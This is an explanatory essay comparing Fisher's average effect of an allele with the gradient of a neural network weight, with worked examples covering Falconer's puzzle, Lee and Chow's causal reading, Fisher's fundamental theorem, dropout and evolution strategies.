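# Parameter gradients and the average effects of genes: credit assigned by averaging over contexts

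## Why compare a gene's average effect with a parameter's gradient?

In population genetics, the average effect of an allele measures how much difference one version of a gene makes, on average, across the organisms that carry it. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher devised the measure. The gradient of a parameter measures how fast an artificial neural network's error would change, on average across a set of examples, if one adjustable number in the network changed slightly. It comes from calculus, and almost all network training relies on it. Both measures score one small part of a large system of interacting parts by averaging over circumstances. Some researchers go much further and write natural selection and network training as one equation. Sceptics reply that the two have little in common except small steps and some randomness.

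### Genes and selection

A genome is all of an organism's hereditary material, and a locus is one place in it. Alleles are the alternative forms of a gene that can occupy a locus. For example, one locus on human chromosome 9 determines the ABO blood group, and its common alleles are A, B and O. Humans carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A person's genotype is the set of alleles they carry, at one locus or at all of them, so someone who inherits A from one parent and O from the other has the genotype AO at the blood-group locus. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of the gene in a population. If 100 people carry 200 copies of the blood-group gene and 120 of those are O, then O has a frequency of 0.6.

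A genotype's fitness is the average number of surviving offspring left by organisms with that genotype. If plants of one genotype leave three surviving seedlings and plants of another leave two, the alleles of the first will tend to become more frequent. Population geneticists measure natural selection by such changes in frequency.

In sexual species, an allele does not stay long with the other alleles it succeeded alongside. When a body makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, so a woman may pass on a single chromosome that carries one allele from her mother and another from her father. Over generations, this reshuffling, called recombination, places copies of the same allele in many different backgrounds. An allele's background is all the other alleles in the genome it acts in.

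### Parameters and training

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Large networks have billions of them, but two are enough to show how training works. Suppose a program predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by *w* and adding a fixed charge *b*, where *w* is now 2 and *b* is 0. One recorded trip of 3 kilometres cost 9 euros, and another of 1 kilometre cost 5. The program predicts 6 and 2, both 3 euros too low.

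The loss is the number that training reduces. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 9 on each trip and so 9 on average. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, with the other parameters held at their present values. For *w*, the slope on a single trip is twice the error times the distance, which gives 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18 on the long trip and 2 × (−3) × 1 = −6 on the short one. The average is −12, and the minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the loss. For *b*, the slope is −6 on both trips, so the gradient is (−12, −6).

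Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

new value = old value − (step size × average slope)

With a step size of 0.01, *w* rises to 2.12 and *b* to 0.06, and the average loss falls from 9 to about 7.3. The program then computes a fresh gradient and takes another step. A real collection of examples may be enormous, so each step usually averages the slopes over a small random sample called a mini-batch, such as 64 trips out of a million. This random sampling is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

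The taxi program also shows how much a parameter's score depends on the other parameters. A fixed charge of 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre fits both trips exactly, so *w* already had its ideal value of 2 before the step. Gradient descent still raised it, because *b* was too low and a larger *w* would partly make up for that. Had *b* been 6, both predictions would have been 3 euros too high, the average slope for *w* would have been +12, and gradient descent would have lowered *w*. The other weights in a network form the background for each weight, as the other alleles in a genome do for each allele.

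### Credit assignment

An animal survives or dies with its whole genome, and a network's prediction depends on all its weights together. Yet selection changes the frequency of individual alleles, and training adjusts individual weights. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part contributed to the result of the whole. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) treat this problem as the essence of learning in both humans and machines, because a learner must identify which of its components are responsible for an error. They propose a new alternative to backpropagation, the standard method in machine learning, which starts from the error at the network's output and works backward, layer by layer, to find the slope for every weight.

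Genetic algorithms are computer programs that search for a solution by mutating candidates and keeping the better ones. Such a program typically evaluates the whole chromosome once and in effect gives every gene the same evaluation. As *Efficient Credit Assignment through Evaluation Function Decomposition* points out, a gene then gets credit for what all the other genes contributed. The same problem occurs in natural selection, where a mediocre allele in an excellent genome leaves plenty of copies.

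In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins used a story about rowing to explain why this problem can be overcome. A coach wants to pick the best crew from a pool with several candidates for each seat. He can't measure an oarsman alone, so every day he shuffles the candidates at random into a few crews and races them against each other. A good oarsman sometimes loses because his crewmates are weak or the wind is against them. But after some weeks the coach notices that certain men are in winning boats more often than others, and he keeps those men. The oarsmen stand for genes, the rivals for one seat for the alleles at one locus, the boat for the body, and the wind for the environment.

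The coach has to shuffle the crews to find out which rowers are good. If the same eight men had rowed together every day, he would have learned how good the crew was, but not how much each man contributed. In nature, recombination shuffles the genes. *Sex as an algorithm* describes sexual reproduction as, among other things, a randomized procedure for deciding whether a genetic variant performs well across all possible combinations. A population only ever contains a tiny fraction of those combinations, but some theoretical work suggests that how a variant performs in that fraction indicates how it would perform in the rest. In the models of *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, alleles that do better across the combinations now present are also the most likely to do better across the far larger number that have not yet occurred.

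### The correspondence

Most of the parallel fits into four rows.

| In evolution | In training | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| An allele at a locus | The value of a weight | Roughly: alleles are separate alternatives, while a weight varies continuously |
| The background: the other alleles in the genome | The other weights in the network | **Doubtful**: a population holds many backgrounds at once, while a network in training has one |
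| The environments that organisms meet | The inputs on which the network trains | Well: both scores average over them |
| Fitness | The negative of the loss | Well: selection tends to raise fitness, and training lowers loss |

The last row is the least contentious. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* treats it as the step that makes the whole parallel obvious. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, considers the difference purely one of convention, since biologists maximize a benefit, engineers usually minimize a loss, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

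The first row needs more justification. In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) matches the genotype with a network's trainable weights, and the phenotype (the organism's observable traits) with the states of the network's neurons. Slopes require quantities that vary smoothly, but alleles are discrete. Vanchurin therefore assigns each allele coordinates on a continuous scale and assumes a smooth map from genotypes to traits that gives the correct traits for every real genotype. Many smooth maps meet this condition, and Vanchurin leaves the choice among them to biological judgement.

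The trouble with the second row is more serious, as the taxi program shows. Suppose every program in a population has *w* = 2, but half have *b* = 0 and half have *b* = 6. The slope for *w* is −12 in the first half and +12 in the second, so it averages zero across the population. Gradient descent on a single program with *b* = 0 gives only the −12, however many trips it averages over, because every trip in the mini-batch is evaluated with the same *b*, just as one of Dawkins's crews would have the same rowers in every wind.

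Frank treats this as a difference of degree. He arranges learning methods along a spectrum, from those that average over a whole population of alternative parameter settings to those that use a single setting. He shows that when the members of a population are nearly alike, the population's averages reduce to the ordinary gradient at a single point. He places stochastic gradient descent partway along the spectrum, as a "quasi-population" method, because it averages over a sample. However, that sample consists of inputs, and the weights stay fixed during the averaging. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), draws a sharper distinction in *Genes did misalignment first*. Sex keeps alleles from always occurring on the same genetic background, which allows selection to act on them separately,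 and Elmore finds no direct analogue of this in gradient descent.

### Who draws the comparison

Biologists have likened evolution to learning since the 1950s, according to *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, a 2025 review by Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues. Leong and colleagues hope the analogy will help turn evolutionary biology, which mostly explains the past, into a predictive science. They also warn against relying on it too heavily, since engineers give training a definite aim and evolution has none. Frank wants one law that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms. He derives it from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change in the members themselves. Vanchurin wants to know which learning algorithm evolution most resembles.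 He says the answer depends on the statistics of random fluctuations in evolutionary change, which nobody has yet measured.

Machine learning researchers often hope the comparison will lead to better algorithms. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) aims to derive advanced training methods from evolutionary principles, and criticizes earlier attempts for borrowing ideas from statistical physics when they could have used ideas from population genetics. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, tries to explain how searches by random mutation have trained networks with as many as a billion parameters, when classical theory predicts that such searches should slow down in proportion to the number of parameters.

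Whitelam analyses about the simplest algorithm of this kind. One parent network produces several offspring, each with a small random change to every weight, and the best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent beats them all. When the mutations are small, the average path of this process follows the gradient downhill, although the algorithm never computes a gradient. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the mean loss over 480 runs tracked that of gradient descent with steps of constant length, until the slope became too shallow for the size of the mutations. To explain the puzzle, Whitelam argues that the slowdown depends on the number of sharply curved directions in the loss surface, which is small for neural networks. He offers this part as a scaling argument, not a proof.

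The result is a strong reason to take the comparison seriously, but it concerns a single line of descent without recombination. In such a line, mutation and selection act on whole networks, one background at a time, so the result does not make the doubtful row of the table any less doubtful. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on parameters but declines to call it natural selection.

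Elmore and other writers on alignment have a more practical interest in the comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced humans, who want many things besides spreading their genes. The more closely training resembles selection, the stronger that history is as evidence about what training might produce, so it matters which rows of the table hold.

Dawkins added a complication to his rowing story. Suppose crews row better when they can talk to each other, and some candidates speak only English and others only German. In a pool of mostly English speakers, a German speaker usually lands in a mixed boat and gets a poor rating, however well he rows. In a mostly German pool, the English speakers suffer instead. The coach ends up with a crew that shares a language, though he only ever rated individuals. But if the pool is evenly split and the men row equally well,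 the two groups earn the same average rating, and the coach's records don't show that language matters, even though it may be deciding every race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) reports a related complaint from philosophers of biology, that accounts of evolution given only in terms of genes may get the "book-keeping" right and still misdescribe the causes. Can an average over contexts, for an allele or for a weight, miss what determines how well the whole performs?

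## What does the average effect of an allele measure?

Dawkins's coach judged each rower by how often his boats won. Fisher's simplest score for an allele, the average excess, similarly compares organisms that carry one allele with those that carry the alternative, regardless of why the two groups differ. The average effect, by contrast, is meant to isolate the difference that the allele itself makes. Fisher introduced both measures in 1930, and geneticists were still puzzling over the average effect half a century later, partly because of his prose. George Price, who devised the Price equation, went through Fisher's derivations line by line and wrote in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972) that the definition of average effect "contains the most confusing published scientific writing I know of".

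### Two averages

A small example makes the difference visible. Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, imagine 100 organisms with two alleles at one locus, here called S and T. Every organism has two copies of the gene, so there are three genotypes: SS and TT, the homozygotes, and ST, the heterozygote. Changing an SS organism into ST raises some measurable trait by 3 units, but changing ST into TT lowers it by 2. If SS organisms score 0 on the trait, the population looks like this:

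| Genotype | Number of organisms | Copies of T | Trait value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| ST | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| TT | 20 | 2 | 1 |

A T allele is helpful when paired with an S allele and harmful when paired with another T. Geneticists use the term dominance for this kind of interaction between the two alleles at a single locus.

To find the average excess, Fisher divided the population into two groups, each containing all the homozygotes of one kind and half the heterozygotes. Here the T group has 20 TT and 20 ST organisms, with a mean of 2, and the S group has 40 SS and 20 ST organisms, with a mean of 1. The average excess of T over S is the difference between these means, 1 unit.

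Some of that difference may be due to other genes. Fisher used the example of human height. Tall people tend to marry tall people, so an allele that adds height tends to occur with other alleles that add height, and its average excess includes some of their effect. Fisher estimated that this made the average excess for height about a quarter larger than the average effect.

He defined the average effect by an imaginary experiment in which a small proportion of the S alleles in the population are replaced with T, while the rules that govern "the frequency of different gene combinations" stay the same. The average effect is the resulting change in the population's total per replacement. In 1941 he described the experiment again and added a formula, which gives the average effect as the slope in a regression of the trait on the number of copies of T. The regression fits the population with the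 straight line that has the smallest total of squared errors. Its slope is the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, divided by the variance of the number of copies. In the example, this is 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 6/7.

So T has an average excess of 1 and an average effect of 6/7, even though no single replacement changes the trait by either amount. With one locus and two alleles, the difference between the two measures depends entirely on how the alleles pair up. If these organisms mated at random, there would be 48 heterozygotes, but there are only 40. Geneticists write this shortfall of one sixth as *F* = 1/6. The average excess equals the average effect multiplied by (1 + *F*), which here is 6/7 × 7/6 = 1. Álvarez-Castro and Yang (2012), in *Clarifying the relationship between average excesses and average effects of allele substitutions*, list circumstances in which the two measures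 differ. The average excess is larger than the average effect when heterozygotes are scarce, as happens when like mates with like or the population is split into separate groups, and smaller when there is a surplus of heterozygotes. Under random mating the measures are equal, which is why many textbooks can treat them as the same.

### Falconer's puzzle

Falconer (1985) found in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'* that Fisher's experiment and his regression line do not in general give the same number, although Fisher evidently thought they did.

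Falconer read the experiment in the most natural way, as picking an S allele at random, turning it into T, and averaging the change in the trait over many picks. The example population has 120 copies of S, 80 of them in SS organisms and 40 in ST organisms. Two thirds of the picks therefore raise the trait by 3 and one third lower it by 2. The average gain is 4/3, whereas the regression slope is 6/7.

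The reverse experiment replaces a random copy of T with S. Half of the 80 copies of T are in ST organisms, where this change loses 3 units, and half are in TT organisms, where it gains 2, so the average is a loss of 1/2. Replacing S with T gains an average of 4/3, so the two effects differ in size, whereas a straight line has the same slope in both directions. Falconer showed that random replacement matches the regression slope only if the population mates at random or if there is no dominance. He found this surprising, since Fisher seemed to treat the replacement of one allele by another as the basis of the whole concept.

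### Lee and Chow's solution

Lee and Chow traced the mismatch to Fisher's condition about the rules of combination, which Falconer had not taken into account. Random replacement changes both how common T is and how S and T pair up. Six typical picks convert four SS organisms to ST and two ST organisms to TT, leaving 36 SS, 42 ST and 22 TT. Heterozygotes are now more common than they would be under the original mating pattern. The measured gain of 4/3 therefore combines the effect of having more T with the effect of a slightly different mating pattern.

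To keep the pattern fixed, Lee and Chow needed a number that describes it. If *P* is the frequency of SS, 2*Q* the frequency of ST and *R* the frequency of TT, the number that works is

λ = *Q*² ÷ (*P* × *R*)

In a population that mates at random, λ equals 1. In the example, it is 0.2² ÷ (0.4 × 0.2), or 1/2. A small set of replacements leaves λ unchanged if the proportional changes in the two homozygotes add up to twice the proportional change in the heterozygotes. Solving this condition gives a mixture of *P*(*Q* + *R*) parts of SS → ST to *R*(*P* + *Q*) parts of ST → TT. In the example, the ratio is 0.16 to 0.12, or 4 to 3.

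Seven replacements in this ratio turn four SS organisms into ST and three ST organisms into TT, leaving 36 SS, 41 ST and 23 TT. The proportional changes in the two homozygotes, −4/40 and +3/20, add up to 0.05, which is twice the heterozygotes' change of 1/40, as a constant λ requires. (In a population this small λ still drifts slightly, from 0.500 to 0.508, but the drift disappears as the population grows.) The first four replacements raise the trait total by 4 × 3 and the other three lower it by 3 × 2, for a net gain of 6 units. The average gain per replacement is 6/7, exactly the regression slope.

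Fisher held the mating pattern fixed because he wanted the effect of allele frequency alone, and he counted the way alleles combine into genotypes as part of the environment. Lee and Chow compare this with a problem from his work on field trials. A fertilizer may affect the purity of the sugar in sugar beets directly, and also indirectly, by changing the weight of the roots. An experimenter who wants only the direct effect has to ask what would happen if root weight stayed the same.

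Their result can be written as a derivative. If μ is the population mean and *p* the frequency of T, then

average effect = ½ × ∂μ/∂*p*, with λ held constant

The factor of one half appears because each organism has two copies of the gene. In the example, seven replacements among 200 copies raise *p* by 0.035, and 6 units spread over 100 organisms raise the mean by 0.06. The slope is 0.06 ÷ 0.035, or 12/7, and half of that is 6/7.

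Apart from the factor of a half, the average effect is therefore the gradient of the population mean with respect to one allele's frequency. This is one case of a much wider link between regression slopes and gradients. Holding λ constant matters, however. In 1941 Fisher objected when the geneticist Sewall Wright casually differentiated mean fitness with respect to allele frequency. The mean depends on the frequencies of all the genotypes, and there are more genotypes than alleles, so the derivative has no definite value until we specify what else stays fixed.

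For a single locus with two alleles, holding λ constant is enough to make the derivative equal the regression slope. Lee and Chow looked for a similar set of numbers for multiple loci, one that would describe the mating pattern without reference to the trait, and found that in general no such set exists. In one two-locus example, holding the obvious candidates constant gave an answer that missed the regression slope by nearly 12 percent, although the error was usually below 7 percent in populations they generated at random. For the derivative to equal the slope, the changes in how alleles combine must average to zero when each genotype is weighted by its distance from the straight-line prediction. So for a whole genome the average effect is still a derivative, but what must be held constant depends partly on the trait. This problem doesn't arise for a network's weights, because an engineer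 can change one and leave all the others unchanged.

### Cause and correlation

Lee and Chow's larger purpose, beyond solving Falconer's puzzle, was to defend Fisher's special terms. Price and others had suggested dropping them and speaking only of regression and covariance. Lee and Chow reply that the two averages express the difference between correlation and causation, which a regression on observed data can miss. They borrow notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that distinguishes observing a condition from bringing it about. For example, seeing mud in a garden is evidence that it has rained, but muddying the garden with a hose won't make it rain.

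They illustrate this with an old genetics joke about a "chopstick gene". A researcher surveys the genomes and chopstick skills of a mixed group of Europeans and East Asians. Many alleles are more common in one population than in the other, so many will correlate with skill. A regression would give these alleles substantial slopes, but substituting one of them in a fertilized egg would not change the resulting person's skill with chopsticks, so its experimental average effect is zero.

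Selection can create this confusion even in a population that starts out perfectly mixed. Lee and Chow simulated 20,000 organisms whose chance of surviving to mate depended on one locus and a randomly assigned environment. Each copy of the better allele added 0.1 to that chance, a good environment added 0.3, and a bad one subtracted 0.3. The regression slope started at the correct value of 0.1. As organisms died over ten intervals, the slope among the survivors fell steadily, although the allele's real effect never changed. An organism with a poor genotype that has survived a long time has probably had a good environment, so poor genotypes look better among survivors than they are. The same kind of correlation arises at universities that admit students for either academic or athletic talent, where the weak students tend to be good athletes.

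This is a serious problem for the regression definition, because Fisher devised the average effect for fitness. The definition survives if the regression uses the values that each genotype would have under experimental control, but then it depends mainly on the experiment. Lee and Chow's experimental version also handles interactions between genes and the environment. It averages an allele's effect over environments, weighted by how common each one is in the whole population, without moving any organism from one environment to another. Fisher was relaxed about the variation that such an average leaves out. In a letter that they quote, he wrote that geneticists "make a present to the environmentalists" of whatever a linear formula cannot express.

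Researchers can't edit thousands of human embryos to measure average effects, but they can compare siblings. A parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, so this comparison is close to a randomized trial. If children who received T from an ST parent differ systematically from siblings who received S, the cause is that locus or one close to it on the chromosome, rather than population history. This assumes that selection did not remove some of the children before they were measured.

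### The same allele in a different population

So far the only interaction has been between two alleles at one locus. Interactions between loci, called epistasis, show more plainly how much an average effect depends on the population. They are easiest to see in haploid organisms, which have a single copy of each gene, as many fungi do for most of their lives. Suppose one locus has alleles A and a, another has B and b, and the four genotypes have these fitnesses:

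| | with B | with b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| **a** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Substituting A for a adds 0.2 to fitness in an organism that has B, and subtracts 0.1 in an organism that has b. If B has frequency *q*, and A is no more likely to occur with B than a is, the average effect of A is

0.2 × *q* − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3*q* − 0.1

The average effect of A is −0.07 when a tenth of the population has B and +0.17 when nine tenths do, although A itself and the numbers in the table are the same in both cases. If *p* is the frequency of A, the population's mean fitness is 1 − 0.1*p* + 0.3*pq*. Its slope with respect to *p* is 0.3*q* − 0.1, which is again the average effect of A. There is no factor of a half here because each organism has only one copy of the gene.

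The average effect weights each background by how often it occurs, and those frequencies change. Suppose that half the population has A and a tenth has B, and that recombination keeps the loci well mixed. B does no harm to organisms with a and helps those with A, so it spreads. A declines at first, because most of its carriers lack B. Once B's frequency passes one third, the average effect of A becomes positive and A begins to spread too. Dawkins's English speakers did well or badly for the same reason, depending on who else was in the pool.

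If the loci are not independent, the average excess and the average effect differ again. If 40 percent of the population is AB, 40 percent ab, and 10 percent each Ab and aB, carriers of A have a mean fitness of 1.14, against 1.00 for carriers of a, so the average excess of A is 0.14. But 80 percent of A's carriers have B, compared with 20 percent of a's carriers. Fitting one linear formula to both loci gives an average effect of 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. The other 0.09 of A's average excess comes from B, and equals the 60-percentage-point difference in how often B is present multiplied by B's average effect of 0.15. The coefficients in such a formula are called partial regression coefficients, and geneticists usually mean these when they refer to average effects at several loci.

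The fit removes the credit A would get only because it tends to occur with B. A's effect still depends on B, and no single number for A could remove that dependence. The 0.05 is an average of two effects, +0.2 and −0.1.

### Additive variance

The average effects of a genotype's alleles can be added up to predict its trait value or fitness. The variance of these predictions across organisms is the additive variance, the part of the genetic variance that a sum of separate allele effects accounts for. Dominance and epistasis account for the rest.

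In the S and T population, the additive variance is the squared slope multiplied by the variance in the number of copies, or about 0.41. The total genetic variance is 1.84, so average effects account for only 22 percent of it, even though a single gene completely determines the trait. The share is this low because a straight line fits the trait values 0, 3 and 1 poorly.

The additive share also depends on the population. If A and B both have a frequency of one half and occur independently, the additive variance in fitness is 0.00625 out of a total of 0.011875, or 53 percent. If B rises to 90 percent while A stays at one half, the additive share rises to 82 percent, because A's effect is now nearly always +0.2. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) stresses that the division into additive and non-additive variation describes a population at a given moment. A large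 additive share is therefore no evidence that genes act independently, since most of the backgrounds in which they would behave differently may just be rare.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher used these quantities mainly in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, now called the additive variance. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics and gave it "the supreme position among the biological sciences". Most readers took it to mean that a population's mean fitness always rises at this rate. That claim holds only under special conditions, and for forty years many geneticists thought Fisher had made a mistake.

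Price concluded that they had misread him. The theorem concerns only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in allele frequencies, with every average effect frozen at its present value. Everything else, including the changes in average effects that follow from dominance and epistasis, Fisher counted as a change in the environment. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the division in a single line:

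change in mean fitness = sum of (average effect × change in allele frequency) + sum of (new allele frequency × change in average effect)

The regression's baseline counts here as another coefficient, whose frequency is always 1. The whole equation is true by algebra. Fisher's theorem is about the first sum, which equals the additive variance when mean fitness is set to 1. If generations are separate and mean fitness is not 1, the sum equals the additive variance divided by mean fitness.

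Suppose the A and B population starts with both alleles at a frequency of one half and the loci independent. Mean fitness is then 1.025, and the average effects are 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. One generation of selection raises A to 0.512 and B to 0.537. Multiplying each increase by that allele's average effect and adding the products gives 0.0061, which is also the additive variance, 0.00625, divided by the mean fitness of 1.025. If recombination then makes the loci independent again, mean fitness rises by 0.0062. The small difference comes from the second sum, because A's average effect has risen from 0.05 to 0.061.

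Without recombination, the successful AB combinations would have stayed together and mean fitness would have risen by 0.0116, almost twice as much. This increase equals the total genetic variance divided by mean fitness. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* explains that in a sexual species, offspring resemble their parents too loosely for selection to use the non-additive part of that variance. Its version of the theorem approximates the whole change in mean fitness, whereas Fisher's gives the exact value of only part of it.

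The missing part can be large enough to reverse the result. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which each individual does better by behaving selfishly. Selection favours the most selfish, and its direct effect, calculated as Fisher prescribed, is to raise mean fitness. But as selfishness spreads, everyone has worse neighbours, and mean fitness falls each generation. The theorem still holds throughout. In Price's reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of a moment earlier, and those conditions keep changing, partly because of selection.

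Price judged the theorem correct but less important than Fisher believed, and he hoped for a deeper one that would measure fitness against a fixed standard. Later work has mostly filled in what Fisher left out. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) derives a formula for the total rate of change that includes the worsening of the environment, the supply of new mutations, and selection in favour of intermediate trait values.

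Researchers also disagree about whether the part that Fisher singled out should be called natural selection. In favor of the name, Frank notes that parents pass changes in allele frequency directly to the next generation, while mating and recombination break up and rearrange genotypes without altering the frequencies. Critics answer that selection acts on real organisms, interactions included, and that removing one force from such a system misleads more than it explains. Frank expects no resolution and recommends understanding both views. The critics have the better case if the aim is to predict mean fitness, as the selfish population shows. But complete calculations are rarely possible in a complex system, and Frank points out that most methods of learning, including gradient descent, also work with partial ones.

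## What does a parameter's gradient average over?

An allele's average effect is an average over many genetic backgrounds. But as the taxi program showed, a weight's gradient averages only over inputs, while every other weight stays at its current value. Some training methods vary the weights as well as the inputs, and they can reach different solutions from methods that vary only the inputs.

### Backpropagation for one weight

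A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and usually puts the total through a fixed curve. The result is the unit's activation. For the weight on the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, the slope on a single input is

slope = activation of *i* × error signal at *j*

The error signal at *j* is the rate at which the loss would rise if the total arriving at *j* rose slightly. At the output, it follows directly from the network's error. For an earlier unit, the training program works backward from the units that *j* feeds into. It multiplies each one's error signal by the weight on the connection from *j*, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of *j*'s curve. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights.

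Both factors depend on the rest of the network. The activation depends on the weights in earlier layers, and the error signal depends on the weights in later layers and on the error, which every weight affects. Many networks use a curve that is flat at zero for negative totals. If the other weights push unit *j*'s total below zero on some input, every weight leading into *j* has a slope of zero on that input, even if that weight would be useful in a network where *j* was active.

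### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one hidden unit and two weights:

*y* = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *x*

Suppose the correct output is *x* itself, so the network is perfect whenever *w*₁ × *w*₂ = 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The activation entering through *w*₁ is *x*, and the output error is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)*x*, which backpropagation multiplies by *w*₂ on its way back. Averaging over the inputs then gives

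average slope for *w*₁ = (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1) × *w*₂

Let *w*₁ be 0.5. If *w*₂ is also 0.5, the output is too small and the slope is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375, so gradient descent raises *w*₁. If *w*₂ is −0.5, the output has the wrong sign and the slope is −1.25 × (−0.5) = +0.625, so gradient descent lowers *w*₁.

In a population of these networks split evenly between the two values of *w*₂, the average slope for *w*₁ is +0.125, so a method that followed this average would lower *w*₁. This change would improve the networks with *w*₂ = −0.5 and make the others worse. If the two kinds stayed equally common, *w*₁ would eventually settle at zero, where every network outputs zero for every input. Yet *w*₁ = 2 would be perfect in half of the networks and *w*₁ = −2 in the other half. Dawkins's coach had a similar difficulty when his pool was split evenly between English and German speakers.

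Ordinary training avoids this compromise because each weight only has to suit the one network it is in. The background still changes during training, since all the weights move at once. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.5375, and the slope for *w*₁ changes from −0.375 to −0.382. After many steps, both weights reach 1. Frank points out that Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, combines gradients from successive steps and so uses the network's own past settings as a kind of population. However, these settings all lie along a single path, and recent ones are nearly identical. The combined gradients would reflect how *w*₁ performs alongside a negative *w*₂ only if training had recently passed through such a setting.

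### Dropout

Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described a simple way to vary the background, called dropout, in 2014, and gave a theory about the evolution of sex as one motivation. For each training example, the program removes hidden units at random, often with a probability of one half. Backpropagation then finds the slopes in the thinned network that remains, and the weights of absent units get a slope of zero. The update is

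new weight = old weight − step size × (slope averaged over inputs and random removals)

After training, the network uses all its units, with their outgoing weights scaled down because more units are now active.

Suppose two hidden units contribute *a* × *x* and *b* × *x* to the output, and the correct output is again *x*. In ordinary training, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives no error, including *a* = 5 and *b* = −4. Dropout with a probability of one half creates four equally likely networks, with outputs of (*a* + *b*)*x*, *ax*, *bx* and 0. With weights of 5 and −4, the output is correct when both units are present, but it is 5*x* or −4*x* when only one is. The slopes averaged over the four networks are +1 for *a* and −1.25 for *b*, so training lowers *a* and raises *b* until both eventually reach 2/3.

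Halving these weights after training makes the output only 2/3 of *x*, so the tiny network gives up some accuracy to get units that work separately. The loss shrinks quickly as units are added. With 100 units, the output is 99 percent of *x*.

Dropout favors units that are useful in combination with many random subsets of the other units. It varies these combinations only crudely, because each unit is either present or absent and the remaining units keep their current weights.

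### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies change every weight. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original 1965 version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. The versions researchers now use on neural networks combine information from all the offspring, including the bad ones.

The program starts from the current list of weights, θ, and creates *N* altered copies. To make copy *i*, it draws an independent random number from a bell curve for each weight, giving a list ε*ᵢ*, and adds σε*ᵢ* to θ, where σ sets the size of the changes. It then tests each copy and standardizes the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If *Zᵢ* is the standardized score of copy *i*, the update is

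new θ = old θ + step size × average of (*Zᵢ* × ε*ᵢ*)

Each step moves the model toward copies that score above the average and away from those that score below it. According to *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026), if the program subtracts the mean score without rescaling, the step runs exactly along the line from the population's unweighted centre to its score-weighted centre.

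For a single weight, the average in the update is the covariance between the changes in that weight and the scores of the copies. This is very close to Fisher's regression, with a small numerical change in place of the number of copies of an allele. The other weights also differ from copy to copy, so the program tries each change in many backgrounds. Because it draws the changes independently, a change doesn't get credit for occurring alongside a good one, except through chance associations in a small sample.

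The method follows the slope of the mean score across the whole cloud of possible copies. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write this quantity as

*F*σ(θ) = mean of *F*(θ + σε) over random ε

where *F* is the score of one model. For a bell-curve cloud, the average of score × ε, divided by σ, has the gradient of *F*σ as its expected value. Engineers often call evolution strategies "gradient-free" because they need no backpropagation, but *Direct From Darwin* rightly counts following the gradient of expected fitness as part of their history.

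The two-weight network shows how this gradient can differ from the ordinary one. Adding random changes of size σ to both weights raises the mean of *w*₂² by σ², and the average slope of the loss becomes

average slope for *w*₁ = (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1) × *w*₂ + σ² × *w*₁

At *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5, a small cloud with σ = 0.1 gives an average slope of −0.37, almost the same as the ordinary slope of −0.375. A wide cloud with σ = 1 gives +0.125, so the weight moves in the opposite direction.

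The final solutions differ too. The ordinary gradient is zero wherever *w*₁ × *w*₂ = 1, so training can stop at (1, 1) or at (10, 0.1). With σ = 0.5, the mean loss is lowest where both weights are about 0.87, or both are about −0.87. Very unequal weights have a higher mean loss because any change in the small weight is multiplied by the large one. Adding 0.5 to *w*₂ raises the product by 5 at (10, 0.1), but by only 0.5 at (1, 1). The averaged solution is less sensitive to such changes, but its product is 0.75 instead of 1.

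The extra term appears because the curvature of the loss varies within the cloud. If the curvature were constant there, the differences in slope on opposite sides of the cloud would cancel, so the average slope would equal the slope at the centre and averaging over weights would not change the expected direction of training.

### A cloud against a point

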